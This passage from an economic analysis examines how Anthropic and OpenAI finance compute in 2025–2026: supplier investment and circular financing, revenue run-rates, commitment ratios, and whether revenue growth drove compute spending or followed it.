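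### Suppliers who invest in their customers

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought the $26.0 billion of stock in November. All of them sell chips, memory or computing capacity, or make the chips that others sell. Cloud companies had also supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing, because a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. InterCapital describes a further $25 billion investment by Amazon in Anthropic alongside Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That investment could pay for at most a quarter of those purchases, so the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

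Suppliers also offer credit. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Adding this $77 billion to the $26 billion of stock gives $103 billion, less than 12% of Anthropic's commitments. Supplier money therefore cannot explain the whole build-out, although it may matter more in the first few years, when Anthropic must pay for capacity before earning anything from it.

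The greater danger is a downturn that hurts cloud companies and AI developers at once. AllMind reports that Amazon marked up its stake in Anthropic by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If demand for agents fell, Amazon would have to reverse some of that gain while losing cloud sales, and would have less money for new data centres. The largest cloud companies were planning to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, so a cut in their budgets would affect every developer, even those whose own sales were holding up.

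OpenAI has a similar tie to Microsoft, which is both a part-owner and a customer. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

These ties can also send one developer's revenue into another's training. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX at the site where SpaceX was training Grok 5. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business (Parekh, in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*). Some of what customers pay for Claude may therefore help fund Grok, a competitor.

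Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the cloud suppliers it depends on could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders.

### Did revenue come before compute?

The order of events in late 2025 and 2026 fits the idea that better agents attract funding. You and Bye think coding agents passed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 late in 2025. Anthropic's revenue run-rate then rose from $9 billion in December to $47 billion in May, and the company raised $95 billion in two rounds during those months. The combined run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, so the growth didn't come only from customers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic.

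But Anthropic ordered the compute that served those customers long before they arrived. It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have arranged much of what it used in the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and the spring of 2025. Its annual revenue run-rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and had just passed $5 billion by August. Its compute for the second quarter of 2026 alone cost $5.6 billion. A bank looking only at current sales would not have thought the company could afford that, so the orders must have depended on expectations of future revenue.

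Anthropic began training models before it had revenue. In May 2021, before it had a product, it raised $124 million for research into reliable and steerable AI from investors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Two years later, it was still spending more than ten times its revenue on compute.

There is also good evidence that training brings in revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This means that most customers switch soon after a better model appears, and many would presumably switch to a rival's model if Anthropic had nothing new. It doesn't mean that sales would have been 80% lower without the new models, because many customers would have kept using the older ones.

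The researchers You and Bye point out that revenue can also grow because existing models spread to more users. If this were the main cause, companies could train less and still sell more for several years. They think wider use and better models have both mattered, and that sales would almost certainly keep growing for a while if progress stopped. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only threefold in 2024, and revenue growth from coding agents may slow in the same way.

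The chip shortage could also make revenue rise with compute, because more compute lets sellers fill orders they had been turning away. Parekh's figures allow a rough test. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose fourfold and its revenue nearly 15-fold. At the earlier revenue per dollar of compute, sales would have risen only fourfold. The remaining factor of 3.7 came from higher revenue per dollar, through better models, more efficient serving and a change in what customers bought.

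In the next quarter, by contrast, compute spending rose by about 77% and revenue by 47%, so much of the extra compute did not bring in sales straight away. Part of the gap is due to the high price of short-term capacity, which made spending rise faster than the number of chips. Anthropic bought that capacity because demand exceeded its long-term supply, so revenue was clearly driving compute purchases here, within months rather than years.

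Expected revenue also affects how companies use the chips they have. OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to free up chips for coding, which had better commercial prospects. That decision moved compute towards agents, but some of the chips may have gone to serving customers, so it isn't evidence of more training.

Compute spending has grown much more steadily than revenue over the long run. In You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. If current sales determined compute budgets, spending and revenue should have moved together more closely. The record fits better with budgets based on long-term expectations and limited by how fast suppliers can build.

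### When money doesn't buy more training

Anthropic had more than $130 billion in the bank in the summer of 2026 and was still short of compute. More money would not have bought much more training that summer, because suppliers need time to build data centres and make chips. Using Anthropic as a case study, Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. An extra dollar of revenue or funding probably has little effect on training in the same quarter, but a much larger effect on the contracts a company signs for later years.

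High revenue isn't necessary for large commitments either. In September, OpenAI's commitments were nearly 50% larger than Anthropic's, although its annualised revenue was much lower. By Parekh's figures, OpenAI had committed about 19 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic about 8 times. OpenAI's suppliers were evidently relying on its future sales and its ability to raise money.

Safety concerns can also limit what a developer earns from a model and change which models it trains. Anthropic sells its Mythos models only to approved customers, mainly in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offers everyone else a version with stronger safeguards. This reduces what it can earn from a model it has already paid to train. OpenAI's limits on using Astra in August also cut training on models of that class, but most of the freed chips went to other models, so the limits affected which models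 OpenAI trained more than how much training it did.

A general slowdown would have a greater effect. Amodei has called for AI companies to pace frontier development together, and Anthropic expects to divide its compute differently if they agree. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Until there is an agreement, most of the $118 billion from the share sale is likely to go into compute for serving customers and training the next models, as investors expect.
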